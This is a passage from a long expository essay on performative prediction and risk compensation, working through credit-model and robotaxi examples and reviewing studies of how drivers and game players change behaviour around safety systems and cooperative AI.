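The optimal model's predictions are off by 6.7 percentage points for both groups. It has a lower loss because its exaggerated predictions push the groups further apart, and an outcome with a 77% probability is easier to predict than one with a 75% probability.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which means fitting the present data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that it is easier to predict. On the data that the stable model produces, the optimal model has a loss of 0.1944, which is 0.0069 higher than the stable model's. Deploying the optimal model then steers the data, which reduces its loss by 0.0111. A bank that tested both models on existing records would miss this reduction and keep the stable one.

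Neither model is good for the first group, whose default rate was 70% before the bank started using predictions. Stability means only that a model's predictions agree with the data they help to produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where nothing people hear contradicts what they already believe.

Minimising performative risk can be worse still for the people involved. Suppose the two groups are initially identical, so that μ = 0 and half of each group default, and let ε be 0.6 and θ lie between −0.5 and 0.5. Each retraining multiplies θ by 0.6, so the model converges to one that predicts 50% for everybody, with a loss of 0.25. This stable model has the highest performative risk of any allowed model. One of the two optimal models has θ = 0.5, so it predicts that everyone in the first group will default and nobody in the second will. Default rates become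 80% and 20%, and the loss falls to 0.2. The bank predicts better because its model has created a difference between the groups. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite earlier proofs that stable models can maximise performative risk.

Stability is still useful for a safety guarantee. A robotaxi design is stable in this sense if the step-out rate the company assumes matches the rate pedestrians adopt in response to the design. The company could then state its collision rate correctly, but that rate could be far higher than the city would accept.

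### When retraining settles

The bank in the example reached the stable model by retraining repeatedly. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this procedure converges to a unique stable model whenever

ε < γ/β,

where ε describes people's response and γ and β describe the loss.

ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map: if the parameters change by some amount, the data distribution changes by at most ε times as much. Perdomo and colleagues measure the change in the data by the Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance. Picture each distribution as a heap of earth. The distance between two heaps is the amount of earth that someone has to move to turn one into the other, multiplied by how far it has to go, using the cheapest plan. When the bank changes θ from 0.2 to 0.24, the outcome changes for 0.8% of borrowers. Since the outcomes 0 and 1 are one unit apart, the distance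 is 0.008, which is 0.2 times the change in θ.

β is the smoothness of the loss, which limits how fast its slope can change as the data or parameters change. γ is its strong convexity, a lower limit on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The proof follows a change through one round of retraining:

1. The institution changes the model by an amount δ.
2. The data distribution moves by at most εδ.
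3. The slope of the average loss therefore changes by at most βεδ.
4. Because the loss curves upwards at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point moves by at most εβδ/γ.

If εβ/γ is below 1, the difference shrinks in every round. This ratio is an upper limit on the loop gain, the share of a change that comes back after people and the institution have both responded. In the borrowers example, β and γ are both 2, so the ratio is 0.2, and the distance to the stable model falls from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002.

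Perdomo and colleagues also showed that convergence can fail if any of the assumptions fails, for example when people respond too strongly to a prediction. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a route on which a forecast of a long trip sends drivers elsewhere and so shortens the trip. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes on a dry day and rain adds 12 minutes, but every minute the forecast adds to 30 makes the real trip ε minutes shorter. If ε is 0.5, the company's successive rainy-day forecasts are 42, 36, 39 and 37.5 minutes, and they settle at 38. This stable forecast is also optimal, because it is right every time.

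Mendler-Dünner and colleagues keep ε below 1 in this example. If it were 1.5, the forecasts would be 42, 24, 51 and 10.5 minutes, and the errors would grow. A correct forecast of 34.8 minutes still exists, as the 1954 argument implies, but each correction moves the company's forecast further from it. If the company moved only halfway to the latest measurement each time, its forecasts would be 42, 33, 35.25 and 34.7 minutes, approaching the correct one. But smaller corrections don't always help. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that once ε reaches γ/β, there are cases in which gradient descent, a method that adjusts the model in small steps, fails to converge whatever step sizes the designer chooses.

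If people's response to a prediction jumps at some value, there may be no stable model. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is ½ or more, and 1 if it is less. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo argue that jumps are common in practice because institutions act on cutoffs. They cite data from public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cutoff. Students' actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff.

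Strong convexity matters even when people barely respond. Suppose the loss is proportional to yθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y is εθ, where ε is positive. For a fixed y, the loss is linear in θ, so its minimum is at one end of the range. If y is even slightly positive, the best θ is −1. That makes y negative, so the next θ is +1, and retraining alternates between the two ends forever, no matter how small ε is. Smoothness rules out a different problem, in which a tiny shift in the data abruptly changes the slope of the loss and makes the best model jump.

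Perdomo and colleagues showed that, under somewhat different conditions, the distance between the stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the data. This bound keeps the two models close when ε is small, but in the example with identical groups, where ε was 0.6, it allowed the stable model to be the worst one available.

### People who change their own data

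Predictions change the outcome in the borrowers example, but they can also change the features that people present to the model. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts students' success partly from the number of books at home. A family that finds this out can buy books, which may help the student get into university without changing how well the student will do. Computer scientists call it strategic classification when people change their features to get a better decision.

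Perdomo and colleagues simulated this with a bank and real credit records. Each applicant wants a low predicted risk of default but pays a cost for changing a feature, and the cost grows with the square of the change. The applicant's best response is

x′ = x − εθ,

where x is the set of features that the applicant can alter, such as the number of open credit lines, θ is the weight the bank's model gives each of them, and ε is larger when changes are cheaper. Other features, such as age, stay as they are. If the bank changes its weights by some amount, each applicant moves by at most ε times that amount, so ε is also the sensitivity of the distribution map. The convergence condition therefore applies directly: retraining settles if gaming the model is expensive enough.

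In this simulation, changing a feature doesn't alter whether the applicant will default. Suppose the bank guarantees that at most 2% of the people it approves will default, and its evidence comes from applicants who had no reason to close a credit line. Once applicants respond, the approved group includes people who look safer but carry the same risk as before. Retraining can make the bank's estimates accurate again, but the original evidence no longer supports the guarantee.

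The bank could instead try to anticipate applicants' response before it deploys a model. In game theory, a Stackelberg equilibrium is the best choice for a player who moves first and knows how the others will react. Perdomo and colleagues showed that in strategic classification, this choice is the performatively optimal model. To find it in advance, the bank has to know what applicants want and how much money or effort each change would take them.

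### Stability by mixing models

Until recently, proofs of convergence required people to respond weakly and smoothly, because a single stable model may not exist when the response has jumps. Even when one does exist, finding it can be computationally intractable. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof by Anagnostides and colleagues that the problem is PPAD-hard once εβ/γ is clearly above 1, so nobody knows an efficient way to solve it.

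Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles by letting the institution choose at random among several models for each prediction. They call such a mixture stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on all the data the mixture produces.

Farina and Perdomo's proof uses no-regret algorithms, which update a model repeatedly as data arrive. The regret after T rounds is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single model in hindsight. An algorithm has no regret if its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the average per round approaches zero. They proved that if an institution runs such an algorithm and then mixes all T models equally, the mixture is stable to within the regret divided by T. The result holds for any distribution map because these algorithms are designed to handle an opponent who sees the current model before choosing the data, and people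 who respond to a model can't cause more regret than the worst such opponent.

Suppose the institution in the example with the jump at ½ retrains on all the data it has collected, not only the latest. Starting from 1, its next predictions are 0, ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖, ½ and so on, gathering around ½. The mixture becomes stable, and its loss approaches that of the best possible model.

But the individual models in the mixture can still be wrong. After the institution deploys the prediction ½, every outcome is 0, so that model is wrong about its own data. The mixture looks right only because outcomes of 0 after one model balance outcomes of 1 after another. Similarly, a robotaxi company might run two versions of its software, one that leads to 2 step-outs per 1,000 encounters and another that leads to 18. An assumption of 10 would be correct for the fleet on average, but too low for every passenger and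 pedestrian who met the second version. A guarantee about average losses could still hold, but a guarantee that no street will exceed a certain rate can't rely on the fleet average.

Randomisation can also give two people with identical features different predictions, which a hospital or court might find hard to defend. A stable mixture, like a stable model, is not necessarily optimal.

The first method also requires an institution to try out many models on people, and the number grows as a power of the accuracy required. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, reduced it to roughly d log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the largest gap from perfect stability that the institution will accept. With ten parameters and a = 0.001, that is about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. On the same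 basis, ordinary gradient descent needs about a million when the loss is convex but not strongly convex. The reduction matters because, as Farina and Perdomo note, a large platform might collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy only a few dozen new models a year.

The new method works by elimination. The institution deploys a model, measures the average slope of the loss on the resulting data, and uses that slope to discard part of the remaining range of parameters. After enough rounds, it stops deploying and calculates how much weight to give each model it has tried in a random mixture. When the required accuracy is finer than 1/d, no method can reach it with substantially fewer deployments in the worst case. If people's response is weak enough that εβ/γ is at most 1, the institution can average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model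 instead of randomising.

These results place no restriction on how people respond, but the second method requires the loss to be convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. Farina and Perdomo give an example of a non-convex loss for which every possible mixture is unstable by at least 0.25. Large neural networks generally have losses that are not convex in their parameters, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to them.

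### When the response depends on history

A distribution map gives the same data for the same model no matter when an institution deploys it. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe this as an environment that reacts to each model as if it were the first. This is a strong assumption about people, who have memories and usually deal with more than one system.

If several companies run robotaxis in one city, pedestrians form habits from all of them, and the step-out rate that one company measures depends partly on its competitors' cars. For retraining to converge with several institutions, earlier work that Farina and Perdomo review requires the square root of the sum of their squared ratios εβ/γ to be below 1. With a ratio of 0.5 each, three companies would meet this condition and four would not, although each would be well within the limit on its own. Farina and Perdomo's mixtures remain stable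 with any number of companies, as long as all of them use no-regret algorithms. The mixture then covers the combinations of models that the companies had in use at the same time.

Memory requires a different kind of model. Farina and Perdomo describe a rule that Brown, Hod and Kalemaj introduced in 2022, in which the data move only part of the way towards the new distribution in each period:

D_t = (1 − α)D_{t−1} + αD(θ_t).

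Here D_t is the distribution in period t, and α, between 0 and 1, is the speed at which people adapt. In the robotaxi example with α = 0.1 per month, step-outs rise from 10 per 1,000 encounters to 11.9 after one month, 18.9 after six, 23.6 after a year and 27.5 after two years, eventually approaching 29. A one-month trial would find about 1.2 collisions per million encounters, which is close enough to the promised 1 that the company might reasonably attribute the difference to chance, but the eventual rate is 2.9. A company that retrained every month would also be fitting its model to habits that were still changing.

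In a 2026 variant by Lee and Zrnic, part of the data responds to the model and the rest comes from outside causes, whose share can change over time. The variant is closer to a real street, where weather and new laws also affect behaviour. Because of these outside causes, an institution can't estimate its own influence simply by comparing data from before and after deployment.

Farina and Perdomo again remove the restrictions and let the data in each period depend in any way on all earlier models. Because such data may never settle down, they define stability for a sequence of models rather than a single model. A sequence is stable if, in the long run, its average loss is no higher than that of the best single model on the data that occurred. No-regret algorithms also produce stable sequences.

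However, this comparison takes the history as given. Suppose pedestrians learned to step out in front of a company's first, very cautious cars, and all its later designs had to cope with that habit. The company's sequence of designs could be stable, because no fixed design would have done better with those pedestrians. A different first design might have led pedestrians to behave differently, but the definition doesn't account for that possibility.

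The rule of gradual adaptation also implies that if the company withdrew its cars, step-outs would return to 10 per 1,000 as fast as they rose. This more hopeful implication may be false. It is plausible for a habit, but a hospital that closed its night shift because an alarm was reliable would not reopen it at a rate of 10% a month once the alarm was switched off.

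## Controlled experiments on people who are protected, or who meet a cautious machine

The most reliable way to measure how people respond to a system is to give it to some of them, chosen at random, and compare them with the rest. Drivers who buy safer cars may already have been more careful, so we learn little about the car's effect by comparing them with other drivers. If the safer cars are assigned at random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the car.

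Researchers have used this method, or a similar one, to study users who might relax because a machine protects them and people who might exploit the caution of somebody else's machine. Few of these experiments ran long enough to count accidents, and most measured something quicker to observe, such as distraction at the wheel or choices in a game played for money.

### How much of the benefit people take back

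Suppose engineers show that airbags cut the risk of injury in a crash by 25%. Casualties may not fall by 25%, as Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid, a Flemish road-safety research centre, explained with this example in 2006. Drivers who feel protected may drive faster, more recklessly or after drinking. If their new habits caused a third more crashes, injuries would return to the old level, and the change in behaviour would have offset 100% of the airbags' benefit.

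The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that in the long run the offset is complete. In his theory of risk homeostasis, each person accepts a certain level of risk, compares it with the risk they perceive, and drives more or less carefully until the two match. A safer car lowers the perceived risk, so its driver speeds up or relaxes until the risk is back at the accepted level. On this theory, only measures that change how much risk people accept can reduce accidents permanently.

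Wilde's article in the ILO Encyclopaedia describes a measure of that kind. A German scheme promised professional truck and van drivers 350 marks for every half-year without an at-fault accident. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades. Wilde acknowledges that drivers under such schemes tend to under-report accidents, though apparently only minor ones. Even if the whole reduction was real, it is weak evidence for homeostasis, because almost any theory of behaviour predicts fewer accidents when drivers earn money by avoiding them.

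Most researchers defend a weaker claim, that people adapt to some measures and to some extent. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997), a study of taxi drivers, assumes that adaptation may cancel some or all of a measure's benefit. It adds that little was known about which features of a measure determine whether people adapt.

If homeostasis is right, a guarantee that assumes people will keep their old habits always fails, and by the same factor as the machine has improved. For the robotaxi, that would mean ten times the assumed number of step-outs. If people adapt only partially, the guarantee may still fail, but someone has to measure by how much.

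Both claims predict that drivers with better brakes go faster, so showing that they do can't decide between the claims. An experiment can separate them only if it counts accidents and compares the count with the number expected if drivers had the device but drove as before.

### Munich taxis with and without anti-lock brakes

Anti-lock brakes keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, so the driver can still steer. Aschenbrenner and Biehl, in *Improved safety through improved technical measures?*, used them to test Wilde's theory directly. They chose anti-lock brakes because few cars had them when the project began, although the brakes had shown clear safety advantages in tests. They hypothesized that the brakes would not reduce accidents, because they do not change how much risk drivers accept.

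The researchers randomly assigned a sample of Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without anti-lock brakes. They collected accident data from 1981 to 1983, and data on acceleration, driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

Wilde regarded the results as strong support for his theory. By his account, the accident rates of the two groups did not differ significantly. The cabs with anti-lock brakes had somewhat fewer accidents in which their own driver was at fault, but more in which someone else was. Instruments recorded extremely hard braking more often in these cabs, and observers riding as passengers noted sharper turns and less accurate lane-keeping. Aschenbrenner and Biehl identified six ways in which drivers compensated, one of which was that they felt safer and paid less attention.

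Random assignment makes this better evidence than most comparisons between cars, and the results support the claim that the brakes changed how people drove. The evidence that this change cancelled the brakes' entire safety benefit is much weaker. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be real. If each group in a trial has 350 accidents, chance can produce a gap of 15% between them, so a true reduction of 10% would usually go undetected.

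The expected benefit is also unknown. Track tests measure how well a car brakes and steers, but the number of accidents that better braking and steering would prevent in Munich depends on how many of the city's accidents involved hard braking or a skid. If few did, there was little benefit for riskier driving to offset, and equal accident rates would not be evidence for or against homeostasis.

Some of the results also have a mechanical explanation. A car that stops sooner gives the driver behind less time to react, which could explain some of the accidents that were somebody else's fault. American crash records later showed the same pattern on wet roads, where cars with anti-lock brakes hit the vehicle in front less often but were hit from behind more often. Anti-lock brakes also make hard braking possible, so more of it isn't necessarily a sign of recklessness.

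Taxi drivers are unusual, too. They spend all day in the car, so they learn quickly what the brakes can do, and they earn more if they arrive sooner. Their offset is probably larger than that of a private motorist, who rarely brakes hard. The driving-style data also come from years after the accident data, so the study can't connect the sharper turns of 1985 with the accidents of 1982.

### Drivers who share the driving with the car

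Taking a corner faster is at least partly a decision, but drivers can become inattentive without deciding to. Inattention matters more in cars with partial automation, which steer and control their speed but leave the driver responsible. Any safety guarantee for such a car assumes that somebody is watching the road and can take over at once. Leaving the driver with little to do makes this assumption harder to satisfy.

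In an earlier trial, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by American insurers, followed volunteers as they got used to driving a Volvo with Pilot Assist. This system keeps the car in the centre of its lane and at a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Over four weeks, the volunteers became more likely to look away from the road and use their hands for something else.

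In *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with groups of 10, 10 and 9 drivers. They estimated the odds of seeing a driver distracted in this way, or with both hands off the wheel, during manual driving, with adaptive cruise control (which regulates only speed and distance), and with Pilot Assist. They compared the first two weeks with the last two.

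In the second fortnight, drivers were more likely to be distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist than when they drove manually. In two groups, the odds of being distracted or hands-free with Pilot Assist had risen since the first fortnight. The nine drivers in the third group were often distracted or hands-free from the start, which Reagan and colleagues had not expected. They suggest that this group drove more in conditions the system handles well, and so relaxed sooner.

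The third group shows why watching for change can fail to detect adaptation. A company that compared these drivers' first two weeks with their last two would have found a steady habit and might have concluded that they were not adapting. Only the comparison with manual driving revealed the problem. A four-week trial can also miss a habit that forms as slowly as the one in the robotaxi example with memory.

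Drivers chose when to switch on Pilot Assist, presumably more often on easy roads, where they might have glanced at a phone anyway. Some of the difference between automated and manual driving may therefore come from the road. The rise between fortnights is harder to explain this way, unless drivers also moved to easier roads as the weeks passed. The trial shows that attention can decline within weeks, but 29 people are too few to give a reliable rate for the driving public.

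For the Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), Britain's National Centre for Social Research reviewed 59 academic studies published since 2017. The review found that drivers often overestimated what partial automation could do and generally trusted it more as they became familiar with it. They paid less attention and were less aware of what was happening around them than when driving manually. Drivers who trusted the system too much were also more likely to misuse it, for instance by using a mobile phone.

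The results on drivers' workload and engagement were mixed, with some studies finding no difference from manual driving. The review calls for larger samples, proper comparison groups, and studies that follow drivers over a long period, all of which the Volvo trial also lacked. It also warns regulators not to rely too heavily on these findings when they assess newer systems that can start a manoeuvre on their own. A manufacturer would have little evidence for assuming that drivers watch the road as well with a new system as they did with the old one.

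### Games against a cooperative machine

People who meet a machine have a different reason to change their behaviour. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a robotaxi expects the car to give way, but is no better protected in a crash than before. Behavioural economists study this kind of choice with games in which players can cooperate or take advantage of each other for money.

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with nearly 2,000 people from an online labour market. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player can then give both players 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so exploiting the first player's trust earned the second player an extra 60 cents.

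Participants knew whether they faced a person or an AI. In the first set of experiments, the researchers told them that the AI was being developed to reason similarly to humans, and programmed it to cooperate as often as human players had. If people cooperated less with the AI, they might not have trusted it to cooperate, or they might have trusted it to cooperate and exploited that.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
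|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43% | 22% |

Lack of trust can't explain these figures. Of the second players in the Trust game, 79% expected a human partner to cooperate and 83% expected an AI to, yet they were far less willing to return the AI's cooperation.

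The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat a machine, because a player who betrays a cooperative partner finishes ahead of the partner but earns 50 points less than by cooperating. The difference in how players treated human and AI partners was small and not statistically significant. People seem to treat a machine much like a person unless they gain by exploiting it. In the Reciprocity game, where the partner had taken a risk purely to be kind, players who exploited an AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a human.

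Chicken is the game that most resembles a street. If both players give way, each gets 70 points. If only one does, that player gets 20 and the other gets 100, and if neither does, both get nothing. Let p be the probability that the other player gives way. The average earnings are

give way: 70p + 20(1 − p) = 20 + 50p
push on: 100p.

Pushing on therefore earns more points whenever p is above 0.4, and its advantage, 50p − 20, grows as p rises. The advantage is 14.5 points against somebody who gives way 69% of the time, as the human players did, and 30 points against a machine that always gives way. This is a reason to expect selfish players to show the upward slope in the robotaxi example, where people step out more often the more reliably the car yields.

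The AI gave way only as often as humans had, so the experiment did not test that slope. Participants expected about the same from both, as 67% predicted that a human would give way and 70% predicted that an AI would. They still pushed on more often against the AI, although they had almost the same to gain, so knowing that the other player was a machine was enough to change their behaviour.

Karpus and colleagues ran four further experiments in which they described the AI differently and told half the participants that it earned money for an institution. People still exploited it in the Trust game, but in Chicken they cooperated more than in the earlier experiments. The researchers attribute this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to people being more cautious and cooperative in general, perhaps because of the COVID-19 pandemic. So the evidence is less stable for Chicken, which resembles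 traffic, than for the Trust game.

### A different result in Japan

The same group later repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared them with the earlier American participants (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*). In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Japanese players cooperated at almost the same rate with humans (41%) and with AI (42%). In the Trust game, 66% of the Japanese second players cooperated with a human and 56% with an AI.

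The odds of cooperating are the number of people who cooperate for each person who doesn't. Among American second players, the odds were about 3 with a human partner and 0.5 with an AI, an odds ratio of 0.17. The Japanese odds ratio was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33 to 1.28. The Japanese result is therefore compatible with no exploitation of the AI (a ratio of 1), but also with a two-thirds drop in the odds of cooperating.

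The paper's abstract describes exploitation as absent in Japan, but the data are too weak to establish this. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. The data do show that second players in the Trust game exploited the AI less in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not statistically significant. The American data were older and came from a different recruitment site, so something other than nationality may have contributed to the difference in the Trust game.

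Japanese players who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.7 for Americans. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues offer this as a possible reason for the difference, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation. If a company sells the same car in both countries, a response function measured in one city may not hold in another, so an assumption could hold after deployment in Tokyo but fail in New York.

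### What drivers say they would do

Games with small stakes leave out the physical side of traffic, such as speed and the risk of a dented door. Surveys can describe a real street, but they involve no monetary stakes. Liu and colleagues (2020) asked drivers how willing they would be to bully automated vehicles. *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (Ma and Zhang, 2022) summarises the result: drivers were more likely to behave aggressively towards an automated vehicle than towards one with a human driver. However, respondents risk nothing by saying this, and some who say they would cut in front of an automated car may lose their nerve when it is moving at 50 kilometres per hour.

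Ma and Zhang suspected that the answer depends on the driver's style. They used a questionnaire to select 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers, with six women in each group. Because of the pandemic, the 36 participants watched driving-simulator recordings at home and answered questions about what they would do.

In the first part, participants imagined following another vehicle through six situations. The automated vehicle was visibly more cautious than the human-driven one, for example waiting three seconds after the light turned green. Aggressive and moderate drivers were more likely to intend to do something other than follow it patiently, with odds ratios of 5.1 and 10.2. Defensive drivers showed no significant difference. The aggressive and moderate drivers also reported feeling more anxious and less comfortable behind the automated vehicle.

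This part of the experiment varied the machine's caution, which the games had held constant, but its measure of aggression was broad. Ma and Zhang counted overtaking, changing lanes and honking as aggressive unless the participant gave safety as the reason. Moving out from behind a car that won't start at a green light is ordinary driving, and most people would do the same behind a hesitant human. Because the cautious vehicle was always automated, the experiment can't distinguish impatience with slow driving from a readiness to exploit machines.

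The second part tested more directly whether drivers would take advantage of an automated vehicle. In one situation, participants wanted to turn left across the path of a vehicle about seven seconds away, and the recording stopped before they could see how it would react. Across all drivers, the type of vehicle made no significant difference. When aggressive drivers were considered separately, they made more aggressive choices against the automated vehicle, with an odds ratio of 2.6. For example, if 30% of them would have turned in front of a human driver, this ratio would mean that 53% would turn in front of an automated vehicle.

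That result is fragile, because it comes from 12 people and only just reaches statistical significance (p = 0.04), and the data don't show that the aggressive drivers responded differently from the other groups. If it is real, it matters for safety guarantees, because collisions depend on the people who take the smallest gaps. An average over all drivers could barely change while a minority becomes much more dangerous.

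An earlier simulator experiment suggests that circumstances matter as well as personality. In 2019, Trende and colleagues told 17 drivers in Germany that automated vehicles drive defensively. When they were in a hurry, those drivers accepted gaps in front of automated vehicles more readily than in front of human-driven ones. When they were not, the difference was not significant. A street count made when few drivers are in a hurry could therefore miss this response.

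### Driving near a car marked as self-driving

A few researchers have tested drivers on a real road. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, had 18 men drive their own cars along a quiet three-kilometre stretch near Rozenburg in the Netherlands. Each man met the same Toyota Prius ten times. On some runs the Prius looked like an ordinary car, and on others it had a fake laser sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. The same professional driver controlled it every time and tried to drive identically, but on the "self-driving" runs he held the bottom of the steering wheel so that his hands were less visible.

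At the start of each run, the participant waited in a car park while the Prius approached at 40 kilometres per hour. They raised a hand and lowered it at the last moment when they would still have pulled out in front of the Prius. The critical gap was the time the Prius would then have needed to reach them. Critical gaps were significantly smaller when the car appeared to be self-driving.

Before the last three "self-driving" runs, half the participants read that the car drove very safely and could predict what others would do. The rest read that it sometimes failed to detect its surroundings. In the reassured group, the average critical gap fell from 8.8 to 7.6 seconds, or by about 14 metres at that speed. In the warned group, it barely changed, from 6.7 to 6.5 seconds. The reassured group also left less room when pulling back in ahead of the car after overtaking it, 1.7 seconds before they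 read the text and 1.3 seconds afterwards.

If those figures are right, a company's advertising affects whether its own assumptions hold. The groups were very small, though, and their gaps already differed by two seconds before anyone had read anything. The groups' averages did not differ significantly before or after the reading, and part of the fall in the reassured group may be a return to more typical values. Participants also only raised a hand and never pulled out, so the measure is closer to a survey answer than to driving. Several said they felt safe because they could see a person in the car.

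Studies disagree on whether drivers follow an automated car more closely than a human-driven one. Soni and colleagues found no significant difference in following distance. About half their participants stayed further behind the "self-driving" Prius and half drove closer. They also summarise two earlier field experiments. In the United States, Rahmati and colleagues (2019) found that nine drivers followed an automated vehicle more closely and more smoothly than a human-driven one. In China, Zhao and colleagues (2020) found that the response of ten drivers depended on their opinion of the technology. Believers drove closer, sceptics kept further away, and neutral drivers made no distinction.

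Zhao's result may explain why Soni and colleagues found no effect. If believers and sceptics changed their behaviour in opposite directions by similar amounts, the average would stay the same even though nearly everybody had changed. The Dutch equipment could also have hidden a modest effect, because each satellite receiver had an error of four metres, or about a quarter of a second at the cars' speed. With samples of 9, 10 and 18 people, chance could also explain the disagreement.

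Even if drivers follow more closely, the effect on safety depends on what the guarantee measures. Ma and Zhang cite the same American experiment as evidence that automated vehicles make the traffic behind them safer, because drivers kept a longer time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is closing. A driver 20 metres back closing at 2 metres per second has 10 seconds, while one 15 metres back closing at 1 metre per second has 15. Smoother driving can lengthen the time to collision even as the gap shrinks. But if the car in front brakes suddenly, the driver with the shorter gap has less room to stop.

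Soni and colleagues noticed that people changed their behaviour only when they were in front of the Prius. A driver who pulls out ahead of a car, or moves back in after overtaking it, leaves the other vehicle to react if something goes wrong, whereas a driver who follows is still responsible for keeping the distance. This fits the games, where people relied on the machine's cooperation most when it was to their advantage. A maker who assumes human drivers will leave a certain gap should therefore worry more about the gap in front of its car than the one behind.

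### The label and the caution

The games and the Dutch road test varied whether people believed they faced a machine, while keeping its behaviour the same. The pedestrians in the robotaxi example responded only to how often a car yielded. A response function that covers both effects could be

r = 5 + 40y + cm,

where m is 1 if people recognise the car as automated and 0 if they don't, and c is the number of extra step-outs per 1,000 encounters that recognition causes. The experiments suggest that c is above zero for some people in some countries. They give almost no information about the slope of 40, because the machines in them were no more cooperative than the humans they replaced.

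If c were 6, a recognisable robotaxi that yielded as often as human drivers would face 16 step-outs per 1,000 encounters instead of the assumed 10. In the original example, the company could keep its assumption true by having its cars yield no more often than human drivers do. With the extra term, no yielding rate would be low enough, since a recognisable car that never yielded would still face 11.

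The company could try to make its cars look ordinary, if it could hide the sensors. Karpus and colleagues discuss disguising machines as people in online and telephone conversations, and warn that this may backfire, because someone who can't tell whether they're dealing with a person or a machine may start to exploit people too. On a street, that would mean more pedestrians stepping out in front of human drivers, who brake more slowly than the robotaxi.

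Another possibility is to make the machine less accommodating. In LMU Munich's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI* (2021), an announcement of the first set of games, Jurgis Karpus asks whether a polite self-driving car that nobody lets into traffic should become more aggressive to be useful. Whether this would restore a safety assumption depends on the slope, which no game between anonymous players can measure. To measure it, a company would have to randomly assign different yielding rates to different districts, run identical-looking cars in all of them, and wait until residents have learned what to expect.

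## Crash records and vehicle data from roads in use

Road records cover far more people than any experiment, but nobody assigned drivers to safer cars at random. Every estimate of an offset therefore depends on a guess about what would have happened without those cars.

### Peltzman's claim that safety rules saved no lives

In the late 1960s, the US government began to require safety features in new cars, such as seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that annual road deaths would have been about 20% higher without them. The economist Sam Peltzman concluded in *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) that the rules had not reduced deaths.

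Peltzman fitted a statistical model to US death rates from 1947 to 1965, before the rules took effect, using a long-term trend and factors such as income, alcohol consumption, driving speed and the share of young drivers. He used the model to forecast the rates from 1966 to 1972 and compared the forecasts with the actual rates. Deaths did not fall well below the forecast, as they should have if the rules had worked as the engineers expected. This implies an offset of about 100%.

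Within that total, fewer car occupants died than the model predicted, but more pedestrians did, and non-fatal accidents also increased. Risk compensation would produce this pattern, since a padded dashboard does not protect pedestrians. However, Peltzman found the split only in the figures over time, not in a comparison between states.

The conclusion depends on the accuracy of the forecast. Suppose the death rate would have levelled off after 1965 without the rules, but the model assumed that it would keep falling by 3% a year. By 1972 the forecast would be 19% too low. If the rules worked as the engineers claimed, they would have cut deaths by 17%. The actual death rate would still be slightly above the forecast, so the rules would appear to have had no effect.

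Critics including the road-safety researcher Leon Robertson also objected that Peltzman's figures included vehicles the rules did not cover, such as motorcycles. Americans bought many more motorcycles in those years, and the riders' deaths could be mistaken for an effect of careless driving by car drivers. In 1984 the economists Robert Crandall and John Graham repeated the analysis with more years of data. They found some signs that changes in driving offset part of the benefit, but the rules still saved a substantial number of lives overall.

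### Seat-belt laws

American states passed seat-belt laws at different times, which gave economists a better comparison than a forecast. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), Alma Cohen and Liran Einav used belt-use and death records from every state between 1983 and 1997. Comparing belt use with deaths directly would be misleading, because people may buckle up more where the roads are more dangerous. They instead used the changes in belt use that resulted from the laws.

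They found that when belt use rose by ten percentage points, occupant deaths fell by about 1.35%. The US road-safety agency, NHTSA, estimates that a belt cuts a front-seat occupant's risk of death by about 45%, which implies that raising belt use from 60% to 70% should cut occupant deaths by about 6%. If risk compensation explained the whole difference, it would offset nearly 80% of the expected reduction.

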